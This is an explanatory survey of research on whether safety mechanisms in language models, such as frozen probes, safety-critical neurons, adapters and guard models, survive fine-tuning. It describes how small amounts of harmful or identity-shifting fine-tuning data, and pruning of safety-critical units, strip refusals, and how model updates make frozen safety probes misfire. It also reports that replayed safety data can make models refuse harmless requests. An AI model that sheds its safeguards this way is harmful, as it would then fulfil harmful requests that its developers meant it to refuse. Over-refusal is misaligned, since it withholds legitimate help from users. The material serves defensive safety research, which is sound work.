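# Do separate safety components survive fine-tuning better than safety trained into the whole model?

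## What it means for a model's safety to survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished language model on new data. Companies use it to turn a general chat model into something narrower, such as a legal assistant or a school tutor. Most of them don't want to make the model dangerous, but the training can still weaken its tendency to refuse harmful requests. In most models, developers teach that tendency through ordinary training of the weights the model also uses for everything else, and fine-tuning can change those same weights. This is *trained-in safety*. A *separate safety component* is an identifiable set of parameters, a token, a classifier head or a module meant to detect harm or enforce refusal. Whether it survives fine-tuning better depends on what it relies on in the rest of the model and how much of the model the fine-tuner can change.

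### How a model learns to refuse

A developer first trains a language model to predict text. This stage, called *pretraining*, adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Over a very large body of text, the adjustments make the model assign a higher probability to each actual next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting *base model* can continue a text, but it does not reliably follow instructions and will often comply with harmful requests. So the developer trains it again, first on examples of good answers and then, usually, by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of response that people prefer. This further training data includes harmful requests paired with refusals.

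Fine-tuning by somebody else works the same way on a smaller scale. The fine-tuner collects requests $x$ with desired answers $y$, and an optimiser changes the weights to reduce the loss $-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, which is small when the model gives each token of the desired answer a high probability. If the data contain no harmful requests, the loss does not measure whether the model refuses them, so the model can stop refusing without any rise in the loss.

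Full fine-tuning updates every weight and can produce higher quality, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer resources. It keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the model computes with $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The model's behaviour may still change even though $W$ does not, because it depends on the sum.

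As a text passes through the model, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called a *hidden state*, for every token. A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes hidden states as input. A linear probe multiplies a hidden state by a fixed set of weights, adds a constant, and flags the text as harmful if the resulting score reaches a *threshold*. The language model that a component reads from or acts on is its *host model*. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained such probes on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, so they classified the prompt before the host model began its response. A harm probe detects the *harmfulness signal*, the information in the hidden states that distinguishes harmful from harmless text, whether or not the model refuses. Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful text scores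 above a random harmless one. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so if every score rises by the same amount, AUROC does not change, even though the probe can start flagging harmless texts.

Researchers usually measure the model's own refusals by the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils. They use the term even when no one is attacking the model. A common test set, HEx-PHI, has 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and a second language model judges the answers.

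### Harmless data and lost refusals

Fine-tuning became a safety problem in its own right in 2023, when *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that training on everyday instructions could make models easier to attack. The study fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of such instructions. One pass through Alpaca raised the attack success rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly raised the rates somewhat less, to 23.9% and 12.1%. In further Llama-2 runs, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more. The paper offers two explanations without deciding between them: catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old behaviour, and a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, in which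 training for one reduces the other.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) suggested why so little fine-tuning could undo a model's safety training. It compared chat models with their base models token by token along harmful answers and found that the two differed mostly in the first few tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests in HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The Llama-2-7B base model, which had never learned to refuse, answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, but starting each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced this to 2.1%. Conversely, starting chat models' answers with a few tokens of a harmful answer raised the attack success rate from near zero to above 50%.

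The training data partly explains why the safeguard sits in the first few tokens of an answer. People do not naturally write examples in which an answer begins to comply and then refuses, and reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, which soon rarely begin badly. A safeguard confined to those opening tokens can be removed with little fine-tuning. In the same work, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps. The researchers then designed a training loss that limits changes to the first tokens. However, the evidence comes from selected models and settings, and the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that finding refusal in a few localised components does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added to the model.

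Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 random Alpaca examples, and its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got through, rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Fine-tuning the Llama model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged, lowered the rate to 2.4% with the same 100 examples but raised it to 44.8% with 5,000.

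The size of that first jump needs careful interpretation. Guo and colleagues trained for five passes at a higher learning rate than the 2023 team used on Alpaca, and the Llama model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, a loss that a careful customer might well notice. They also counted every answer that their judge rated unsafe, while the 2023 team counted only answers with the worst possible score. Other tasks do less harm. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on four ordinary classification and reasoning tasks, with 9,000 examples each, and the average attack success rate rose by 7.7 points. One of the five, GLM-4-9B, became slightly safer on all three of their benchmarks after training on news classification. Benign fine-tuning often erodes refusals, but the amount varies widely with the method and the data.

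### Where a safety component can sit

Researchers can find some safety components in an ordinary model after training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) collects findings of this sort, including a small fraction of neurons that are safety-critical and a single direction in the hidden states that controls refusal. *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* sorts a model's units into safety-critical, utility-critical, mixed and redundant ones, in order to freeze some of the safety-critical units while the rest adapt to a new task. Because nobody designed these components as separate parts, their boundaries are estimates, and fine-tuning can still change any safety-critical parts the search missed.

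Other components are built into the model's computation. A developer can add a classification token whose hidden state is used to classify the request, or a single "safety bit" on which the rest of the answer depends, and train the model with that component in place. The boundary between the component and the rest of the model is then exact, but the developer still has to make sure the answer keeps depending on the component, because ordinary training can weaken that dependence like anything else the model has learned.

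A third family of safety components attaches to the model from outside. It includes probes, safety adapters and guard models. Safety adapters are small sets of extra weights that push a model towards refusal. To make theirs, Wang and colleagues deliberately degrade a copy of a safe model, then train LoRA matrices that restore the original's behaviour. They add these matrices to other fine-tuned models in the same model family, with one adjustable multiplier per selected layer. Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are whole language models that read requests and answers as text. According to Duan, a guard model is easy to reuse with another host but has no access to the host's hidden states, while a probe reads those states and therefore depends on the geometry of one particular version of the model.

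### Three conditions for survival

The basic test for trained-in safety is to compare the attack success rate before and after fine-tuning. For a separate component, survival can be broken down into three conditions. Its parameters must stay intact, the hidden states it reads must still carry the signal in a form it can detect, and its decision must still control the model's output. Any one of these can fail while the other two hold.

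A safety component's own parameters can fail while everything around them still works. Suppose a developer freezes the host model and continues training only a classifier head, using a thousand harmless questions all labeled "safe". The head can reduce its error almost to zero by scoring every text as safe. The hidden states haven't changed, so a newly trained probe would still find the harmfulness signal, and the surrounding software still acts on whatever the head returns. Freezing the head would have prevented this failure, which is why freezing is the remedy most people think of first.

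Freezing a probe does not stop the model's hidden states from changing. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, froze probes and their thresholds, each set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then replaced the underlying model with an updated public version. In the worst of their 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison where the false-alarm rate shifted this badly, so the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before. The false-alarm rate changed because the scores shifted while the threshold stayed fixed. In one comparison, the shift made the probe more permissive than intended. These tests swapped published checkpoints, and a customer's fine-tuning may shift the scores more or less. A guard model avoids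 this problem because it reads only text, but that text still needs to resemble its training data.

Even a good classifier has no effect if someone runs the model without the code that blocks flagged answers. Fine-tuning can similarly override a refusal signal that is still present inside the network. Guo and colleagues decoded the hidden states of their fine-tuned model layer by layer into scores for refusal words and compliance words. The refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, as it had before fine-tuning, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to 0%, which also suggests that fine-tuning had overridden the refusals without erasing them. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found separate directions in the hidden states for harmfulness and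 refusal. Pushing the hidden states along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's internal assessment of whether the request was harmful.

The cause of failure is harder to identify in experiments with frozen neurons. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), freezing safety-critical neurons counteracted the loss of refusals only when the fine-tuning set had ten examples and more than half of the neurons stayed frozen. The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen neurons, which would mean that the safety verdict no longer controls the output. But drift in the neurons' inputs would lead to much the same behavior, so the attack success rate alone isn't enough to tell the two causes apart.

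### Who does the fine-tuning

In *benign fine-tuning*, the data are harmless and the fine-tuner wants the model to stay safe, so they will follow instructions such as keeping certain weights frozen or re-checking a probe afterwards. Any damage is accidental, and the main danger is that nobody checks for it.

In the next setting, a hostile customer uploads a dataset and the provider trains the model on it in its own environment. The customer can use the resulting model but never sees the weights. When Qi and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo this way in 2023, the only setting they could choose was the number of training passes. Ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, raised the attack success rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Screening the data would not have been enough. In a separate attack, ten examples with no toxic content trained the model to call itself an absolutely obedient agent, which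 raised the rate from 0% to 87.3%. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor a GPT-4 judge flagged any of those examples. However, the provider can keep a classifier on its own servers. The uploaded data can shift the hidden states that the classifier reads, but it cannot change the classifier's parameters or switch it off.

Fewer providers may offer this kind of access in future. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before, and its remaining customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Google Cloud offers supervised fine-tuning of its Gemini models.

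An attacker with *full access to the weights* chooses the data, training method and software, and can edit or delete any part of the model directly. *Tamper resistance* is a safeguard's ability to withstand such deliberate changes, including adversarial fine-tuning. Developers who publish weights have begun to test such attacks themselves. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned its open model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The test measured how dangerous the model could become, but not whether its refusals would last.

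One model can face both kinds of attacker. In July 2026, Thinking Machines released the full weights of its model Inkling on Hugging Face and also offered the model for fine-tuning on Tinker, its own customisation service, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). If the company ran a classifier beside Inkling on Tinker, that classifier would not protect a downloaded copy.

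## How new training overwrites old behaviour, and what freezing can protect

When a neural network learns a second task, it often loses its ability to do the first. Researchers have studied this *catastrophic forgetting* since the late 1980s, and the loss of refusals after benign fine-tuning looks like a case of it. Continual learning, the field that tries to train networks on successive tasks without such losses, has three main remedies: replaying old data, penalising changes to important weights, and reserving parameters for each task. Separate safety components use the third.

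### Why a gradient step can erase an old skill

At each training step, the optimiser computes the gradient of the loss on the new data, $\nabla L_{\text{new}}$, which is the direction in which that loss rises fastest. It then moves the weights a small distance $\eta$ the opposite way. To a first approximation, the effect on the loss for an old task is

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}.$$

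The old loss also falls if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, but rises if they conflict. The optimiser never computes $\nabla L_{\text{old}}$, so it updates the shared weights to reduce the new task's loss even when this raises the old one.

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated the effect with handwritten digits. Each task used the same images with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. Once ordinary training moved to the second task, performance on the first dropped, and it kept falling with more training and more tasks. The network had enough capacity for both tasks. Many settings of the weights solve a task equally well, so there is probably a solution to the second task close to the solution to the first, but ordinary training has no term that favours it.

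### Replay, penalties and reserved parameters

Replay puts the missing term back. The developer mixes stored examples of the old task into the new data, and the optimiser then reduces both losses together. Its protection covers the stored examples, and anything beyond them depends on how well the model generalises. Some versions store more than the examples. *Dark experience replay* (DER) also keeps the old model's logits, the raw scores it gave to each possible next token, and penalises the new model for departing from them. A-GEM (averaged gradient episodic memory) uses the stored examples only to check each update. If the new gradient $g$ conflicts with the gradient $g_{\text{old}}$ on those examples, it removes the conflicting part:

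$$g \leftarrow g - \frac{g \cdot g_{\text{old}}}{\lVert g_{\text{old}} \rVert^2} \, g_{\text{old}}.$$

By the approximation above, the average loss on the stored examples then stays level. That holds only for small steps, because the approximation does.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, needs no old data while the new task is being learned. It minimises

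$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i}\right)^2.$$

Here $L_B$ is the loss on the new task B, $\theta_i$ is the model's $i$-th weight, and $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is the value that weight had after the old task A. $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. $F_i$, a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, estimates how sharply the loss on task A would rise if weight $i$ moved. The penalty resists changes to a weight more strongly when the old task depends on it more. When the researchers penalised changes to all weights equally, the network forgot less but could not learn the new task properly. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning.

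EWC makes forgetting less likely but does not rule it out, because its penalty still lets weights move. Setting the derivative of the EWC loss to zero shows that each weight settles at a distance of $\frac{1}{\lambda F_i}\left|\frac{\partial L_B}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$ from its old value. Important weights move less, but a large enough gradient from the new task will still move them. The penalty also treats each weight separately and approximates the old loss well only near the old solution.

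Reserving parameters does rule it out, under certain conditions. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, trained one network, or *column*, on the first task, froze it, and added a new column for the second. With two columns, layer $i$ of the new one computes

$$h_i^{(2)} = f\left(W_i^{(2)} h_{i-1}^{(2)} + U_i^{(2:1)} h_{i-1}^{(1)}\right),$$

where $h^{(1)}$ and $h^{(2)}$ are the hidden states of the old and new columns, $W$ and $U$ are weights that the second task trains, and $f$ is a simple non-linear function. The new column can use the old one's features, but no connection runs the other way. The old column therefore gives exactly the same output for the same input, however long the second task trains.

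*An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) calls this an extreme version of *parameter isolation*. Its drawbacks are that the network grows with every task and that choosing the right column requires knowing which task an input belongs to. In a safety system, that would mean knowing in advance which requests are harmful, unless the safety column runs on every request.

### Safety as the old task

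In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) applied several of these methods to language models, treating refusal as the old task and a customer's data as the new one. They first trained the LLaMA2-7B base model for safety on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests paired with refusals. Then they fine-tuned it with LoRA on school maths problems, film-review sentiment or Python code. In a second experiment, harmful examples made up a tenth of the customer's data. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

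| Method | Maths | Sentiment | Code | Maths with 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 76.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | not tested |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 16.6% |
| DER | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 2.3% |

EWC left the model unsafe after the maths training, and on code it cut the share of problems solved from 20.7% to 8.5%. A-GEM worked well until the data included harmful examples, whose gradients directly oppose those of the refusals. DER held the rate to 4.8% even when 30% of the data was harmful, but it lowered maths accuracy by one to three points. It used only 250 stored safety examples for the maths task, and 50 worked nearly as well. The conditions favoured replay, though, because the stored examples came from the same dataset that had taught the model to refuse.

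The study also tried *learning without forgetting*, which stores no safety examples and instead penalises changes in the model's last hidden states on the customer's own data. The attack success rate was 2.7% when a tenth of the maths data was harmful and 55.6% when a fifth was. The paper prints the same three rates for this method on clean data and on 10% harmful data, so one set may be a copying error, and the 2.7% figure needs some caution.

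In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained finished chat models on code, German summaries and science questions, in all six possible orders. Plain fine-tuning raised the average attack success rate from 5.8% to 33.5% on Llama-3-8B and from 52.1% to 68.7% on Mistral-7B. The increase depended heavily on the order. On Llama, the science questions raised the rate only to 10.4% when they came first, but the sequences that ended with them averaged 47.7%.

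They then compared two uses of replay, with the same 500 stored examples for each. Training Mistral on the stored safe answers cut its attack success rate to 1.0%, but the model refused 66.4% of a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, up from 13.0%. Matching the original model's logits, as DER does, raised those refusals only to 18.1% but left the attack success rate at 46.7%. Logit matching preserves the old behaviour, including its faults. It looked so effective in *Unforgotten Safety* because the model it copied was already very safe. Scores on the three new tasks were similar under every method, so a customer who checked only those would not notice the extra refusals. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also found that too many safety examples made models reject harmless queries.

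Safety training can also interfere with a model's existing general abilities. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treated safety as the new task and general ability as the old one. They computed gradients on small sets of general data and removed any part of each safety update that lay along those gradients. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised the average gain across safety and general benchmarks from 19.74% to 32.98%. Like A-GEM, the method protects the old losses only to first order.

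EWC's results are uneven elsewhere too. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned three models on four harmless tasks in sequence and averaged the attack success rate over the stages. EWC lowered this average from 36.7% to 17.4% on Qwen2.5-7B but only from 44.2% to 40.2% on Llama-3.1-8B. On a second set of attacks, the Llama model did slightly worse with EWC than without it. The penalty can protect safety only if the Fisher estimates pick out the weights that safety depends on, and these results give little reason to assume they do.

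### Reversion towards pretrained behaviour

Forgetting explains why safety can decline, but not what behaviour replaces it. Several studies suggest that the model tends to drift back towards its behaviour before safety training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency *elasticity*. They treat a language model as a compressor of its training data and derive that a little extra training worsens its fit to each earlier dataset at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If pretraining used a thousand times as much text as safety training, the fit to the safety data would worsen roughly a thousand times as fast. This ratio is not a forecast for any real model, because the derivation assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data and treats the model as if it had trained on all the datasets together, whereas fine-tuning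 comes afterwards.

Their experiments support the general direction. They trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safety training started out safer but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. In similar tests, larger models and those with more pretraining declined more steeply at first. But the second round of data was unsafe, so these tests can't fully distinguish returning to old behaviour from learning new harmful behaviour.

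Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tried to separate the two. They split the change in a model's safety during fine-tuning into a *driving force*, which depends on the new data, and a *rebound force*, which depends on the model's current state. In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound force at a given token is

$$F_{\text{rebound}} = -\pi^+ \sum_i (\tilde{\pi}^+_i)^2 + \pi^- \sum_i (\tilde{\pi}^-_i)^2.$$

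Here $\pi^+$ is the probability that the model's answer will be safe, and $\pi^- = 1 - \pi^+$. The term $\tilde{\pi}^+_i$ is the probability that token $i$ comes next, given that the answer will be safe, and $\tilde{\pi}^-_i$ is the same for unsafe answers. A sum of squares is largest when one token has nearly all the probability. A model that almost always refuses, and always in the same words, should therefore be the most likely to lose its refusals.

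To test this, the researchers gave base models safety data of varying diversity, from a single refusal template to answers in many styles, and then trained them on harmless Alpaca instructions. Among equally safe models, those with narrower safety data lost their safety faster. Models that the researchers had trained to misbehave also recovered within a few steps of benign training. This suggests that fine-tuning undoes recent, narrow training of any kind, and that safety training is vulnerable because it usually comes late and uses little data. Huang and colleagues did not measure the two forces directly, and their theory covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data.

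When models that had fallen to the same low score were trained on the safety data again, those that had received more safety training before relearned it faster. Huang and colleagues attribute this to changes in the model's token probabilities that remain after the visible loss of safety.

Bach and colleagues found signs that particular training examples cause reversion. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the 20% of a harmless dataset that produced the largest gradients, and separately on the 20% whose gradients were closest to the median size. The large-gradient examples left the model closer to its pretrained version and further from its safety-trained one, with an attack success rate of 18.4%, compared with 5.8% for the near-median examples. Many of the large-gradient examples were questions with very short answers, unlike the wordy replies that chat models normally give. In the four-task sequence,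 training only on near-median examples reduced Qwen2.5's average attack success rate from 36.7% to 10.2%. Capping the size of the gradients reduced it only to 31.2%, so large steps are not the whole explanation. Selecting the examples increases computation by about half.

### What a frozen component still depends on

Fine-tuning cannot change a frozen component's own parameters. In a progressive network, this is enough to preserve the old skill because everything that feeds the old column is also frozen. A frozen probe on a model being fine-tuned lacks this protection, because even LoRA changes the hidden states that the probe takes as input.

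A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose hidden states have only two dimensions and a frozen probe has weights $(1, 0)$ and a threshold of 1, so its score is the first coordinate. Harmless text sits at $(0, 0)$ and scores 0, while harmful text sits at $(2, 0)$ and scores 2, so the probe classifies both correctly.

If fine-tuning rotates the hidden states by 70 degrees, the harmless text stays where it was, but the harmful text moves to $(2\cos 70^\circ, 2\sin 70^\circ)$, or about $(0.68, 1.88)$. Its score drops to 0.68 and the frozen probe misses it, because the harmfulness signal now lies mostly in a direction the probe doesn't measure. The two texts are still as far apart as before, and a refitted probe with weights $(0.34, 0.94)$ would score the harmful text 2 again.

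Suppose instead that fine-tuning adds $(1.2, 0)$ to every hidden state. The harmless text now scores 1.2 and the harmful text 3.2. The ranking hasn't changed, so AUROC is still perfect, but the probe flags the harmless text. Raising the threshold to 2.2 would fix this without changing the weights. The false alarms Shire and Kim measured on real probes were of this second kind.

Freezing a component protects its parameters but not its inputs. This also applies to frozen neurons inside the model, which receive their inputs from earlier layers.

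Fine-tuning can rotate the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in real models. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked the difference between the average hidden states for the two kinds of prompt. After plain fine-tuning on three tasks, this vector had turned by about 43 degrees on Mistral and 27 degrees on Llama, and it had become 28% and 12% shorter. They did not test a frozen probe, but these figures imply that if one read along the original direction, the average gap between harmful and harmless prompts would shrink to roughly 53% of its former size on Mistral and 78% on Llama. Training on stored safe answers turned Mistral's vector slightly further than plain fine-tuning did, though it also cut the attack success rate to 1.0%. An old probe could therefore go out of date while the model's own refusals improved.

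A developer can keep the probe's inputs fixed by also freezing every layer up to the one the probe reads, but this leaves fewer weights to learn the new task. Alternatively, the developer can run an unmodified copy of the original model alongside the fine-tuned one and have the probe read the copy, but then every request has to be processed twice.

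## Freezing the neurons or weight directions that carry safety

An ordinary chat model has no part labelled "safety", so developers have to find one before they can freeze it. Researchers have searched among single weights, neurons, and directions in which whole weight matrices can change. Freezing what they found protected refusals almost completely in some experiments and hardly at all in others. Much of this difference seems to come from how hard each team trained the model and how much of it they froze.

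### Finding the units behind a refusal

Jianwei Li and Jung-Eun Kim, in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, propose that safety training mainly teaches a model one yes-or-no decision: fulfil the request or refuse it. If so, a small number of units might be enough to carry the decision. A unit here is a single neuron in a feed-forward layer or a single channel in an attention layer. Both kinds of layer compute $B\sigma(AX)$, where the matrix $A$ produces the units' activations and the matrix $B$ passes them on to the rest of the model. Li and Kim score unit $j$ by

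$$I_j = \lVert b_j\rVert^2 \cdot \frac{\sum_n (z_{nj} - \bar{z}_j)^2}{N-1}.$$

$N$ is the number of sample texts, $z_{nj}$ is the unit's activation on text $n$, $\bar{z}_j$ is its average activation, and $b_j$ is the column of $B$ that holds the unit's outgoing weights. The score is therefore the variance of the activation multiplied by the squared size of those weights.

Li and Kim compute the score twice. The safety score $I_S$ uses 420 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public test set, paired with Llama-2's refusals. The utility score $I_U$ uses ordinary Alpaca instructions with the safety-related ones filtered out. Suppose a unit's outgoing weights contribute a factor of 0.5 to both scores, and its activation has a variance of 4 on the refusals but 0.2 on the ordinary instructions. Then $I_S = 2$ and $I_U = 0.1$, and the gap comes entirely from the activations. After rescaling the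 scores within each layer, they treat the units with the highest $I_S - I_U$ as candidates for the safety-critical group and those with the lowest as candidates for the utility-critical group. Units with a small $I_S + I_U$ are candidates for the redundant group, and the remaining units are mixed.

The ranking is only a first guess, because a unit that responded identically to every harmful request would score close to zero even if the model needed it to refuse. Li and Kim therefore check each group by deleting its units (pruning) and measuring what the model loses. They shrink the group until deleting it harms one ability but leaves the other mostly intact.

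In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the safety-critical group made up 1.3% of the units. Deleting it raised the attack success rate on 100 AdvBench prompts from 3% to 19% with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and from 18% to 84% without one. The paper reports averages of 10% before deletion and 66% after, although 19% and 84% average 51.5%. Accuracy on six general benchmarks fell only from 58.3% to 56.9%. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, deleting 1.4% of the units raised the average attack success rate from 15.5% to 86.5% and lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

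A small set of units is necessary for refusing, but these figures imply that about 71% of the units in Llama-2 and 85% in Llama-3 are mixed, meaning they contribute to both safety and general ability.

Wei, Huang and colleagues had found something similar for individual weights in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. One of their scores, $|W_{ij} \nabla_{W_{ij}} L|$, estimates how much the loss on a set of answers would change if the weight $W_{ij}$ were set to zero. They selected weights that ranked highly on refusals but not on ordinary instructions. Deleting less than 3% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's weights, chosen this way, raised its attack success rate from zero to about 90%, while its accuracy fell from 58% to just over 50%.

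The subtraction step was essential. When they deleted the weights with the highest safety scores and ignored utility, the refusals disappeared, but accuracy also dropped to about 35%. Many of the weights that matter most for refusing also matter for producing coherent text. The team also looked for safety-critical parts by training a linear probe on each attention head. For about half of the heads, the probe could distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Yet deleting the most accurate heads damaged refusals less than deleting the selected weights, so a component can carry information about harmfulness without being the part that makes the model refuse.

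### What freezing preserved in harmless fine-tuning

Li and Kim next fine-tuned whole models on harmless data while holding the safety-critical units fixed. Because that group is so small, they also froze some of the mixed units. One version froze the "top 6%", meaning the mixed units most important to safety, up to 6% of all units in the model. Together with the safety-critical units, this fixed about 7.3% of Llama-2's units. The other version froze every mixed unit, which fixed about 72% of the model. The table gives the share of HEx-PHI instructions for which GPT-4 gave the model's answer the worst possible harm score. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

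| Model and training data | Before | Nothing frozen | Safety units and top 6% of mixed units frozen | Safety units and all mixed units frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 0.3% | 18.8% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | 0.3% | 11.5% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Alpaca | 3.0% | 23.0% | 19.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Dolly | 3.0% | 37.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |
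| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Alpaca | 18.8% | 70.0% | 58.8% | 54.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 18.8% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 62.8% |

For Llama-2 trained on Alpaca, the lighter version prevented 56% of the rise in harmful answers and the heavier one 73%. Freezing ten times as many units therefore gave a fairly small improvement, and in a separate test the benefit began to level off once the frozen mixed units passed 9%. The same models were also more resistant to GCG, an automated attack that adds an optimised string of text to a request. GCG's success rate rose from 33.3% to 53.1% after plain Alpaca training, but only to 40.3% with the lighter freezing.

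Freezing helped Llama-3 much less, preventing only about a fifth of the rise after Alpaca training, whichever version Li and Kim used. They speculate that Llama-3 infers the intention behind a harmful request, which creates more chances for mistakes. Freezing can at best preserve the safety a model has, and Mistral was already answering many harmful requests before fine-tuning. With GSM8K, the lighter version prevented only 4% of the rise in Mistral.

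Li and Kim trained the frozen models for twice as many epochs (passes through the data), so that their final training loss was no higher than the ordinary models'. This answers the objection that the frozen models stayed safer because they had learned less. Scores on ten general benchmarks were also similar with and without freezing. However, they ran one epoch with all the mixed units frozen before switching to the lighter version, so the 7.2% figure does not show what freezing 7.3% of the model would do from the start. In the Llama-3 runs, they also kept the first 12 of the model's 32 blocks fixed to save computing power. The harmful rate still rose to 18.7%, even though the model had much less freedom to change than the column heading suggests.

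The results also depend on the judge. When Llama Guard 3 graded the same HEx-PHI answers, Llama-2's harmful rate rose from 2.4% to 18.4% after plain Alpaca training and to 12.1% with the lighter freezing. By that measure, the freezing prevented 39% of the rise.

It is also unclear how much the exact choice of units matters. Li and Kim compared their selection with a rival method that ranks neurons by their importance to safety and leaves out those that matter for general text. With 6.3% of the model frozen, the rival's rate, as measured with Llama Guard, was 12.4%, almost the same as Li and Kim's 12.1%, though the rival did worse on AdvBench. Li and Kim's method had a clearer lead over freezing nine neighbouring blocks, with a rate of 8.2% against 12.1% when each method froze about 28% of the parameters.

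The study didn't include a run that froze an equal number of randomly chosen units. Li and Kim's tests of LoRA and two other methods that train only a small number of added parameters are a partial substitute. These methods produced harmful rates of 24.8% to 26.4% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, worse than full fine-tuning, so training fewer parameters does not protect safety by itself. But they also add new computations to the model and use higher learning rates, so the tests can't show what freezing random units would have achieved.

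### Why an earlier test found so little benefit

Wei and colleagues had come to a much gloomier conclusion in 2024. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 Alpaca examples and froze the weights with the highest safety scores. These were the attack success rates on AdvBench:

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 29% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
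| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

With ten examples, freezing helped noticeably. With 50 or 100, it made no difference until two-thirds of the weights were frozen, and then the rate fell by only five or six points.

The number of fine-tuning examples is a poor measure of how much the training damages safety. Li and Kim rely on it when they present their method as far more robust than the earlier one, because theirs preserved safety through all 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset and the earlier one failed after 50. With nothing frozen, Li and Kim's run on all of Alpaca raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers to 5.3%, while Wei and colleagues' run on 100 examples raised it to 94%. Both teams tested on AdvBench and counted an answer as harmful if it lacked the usual refusal phrases. Guo and colleagues also saw very large increases after only 100 examples when they trained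 at a high learning rate.

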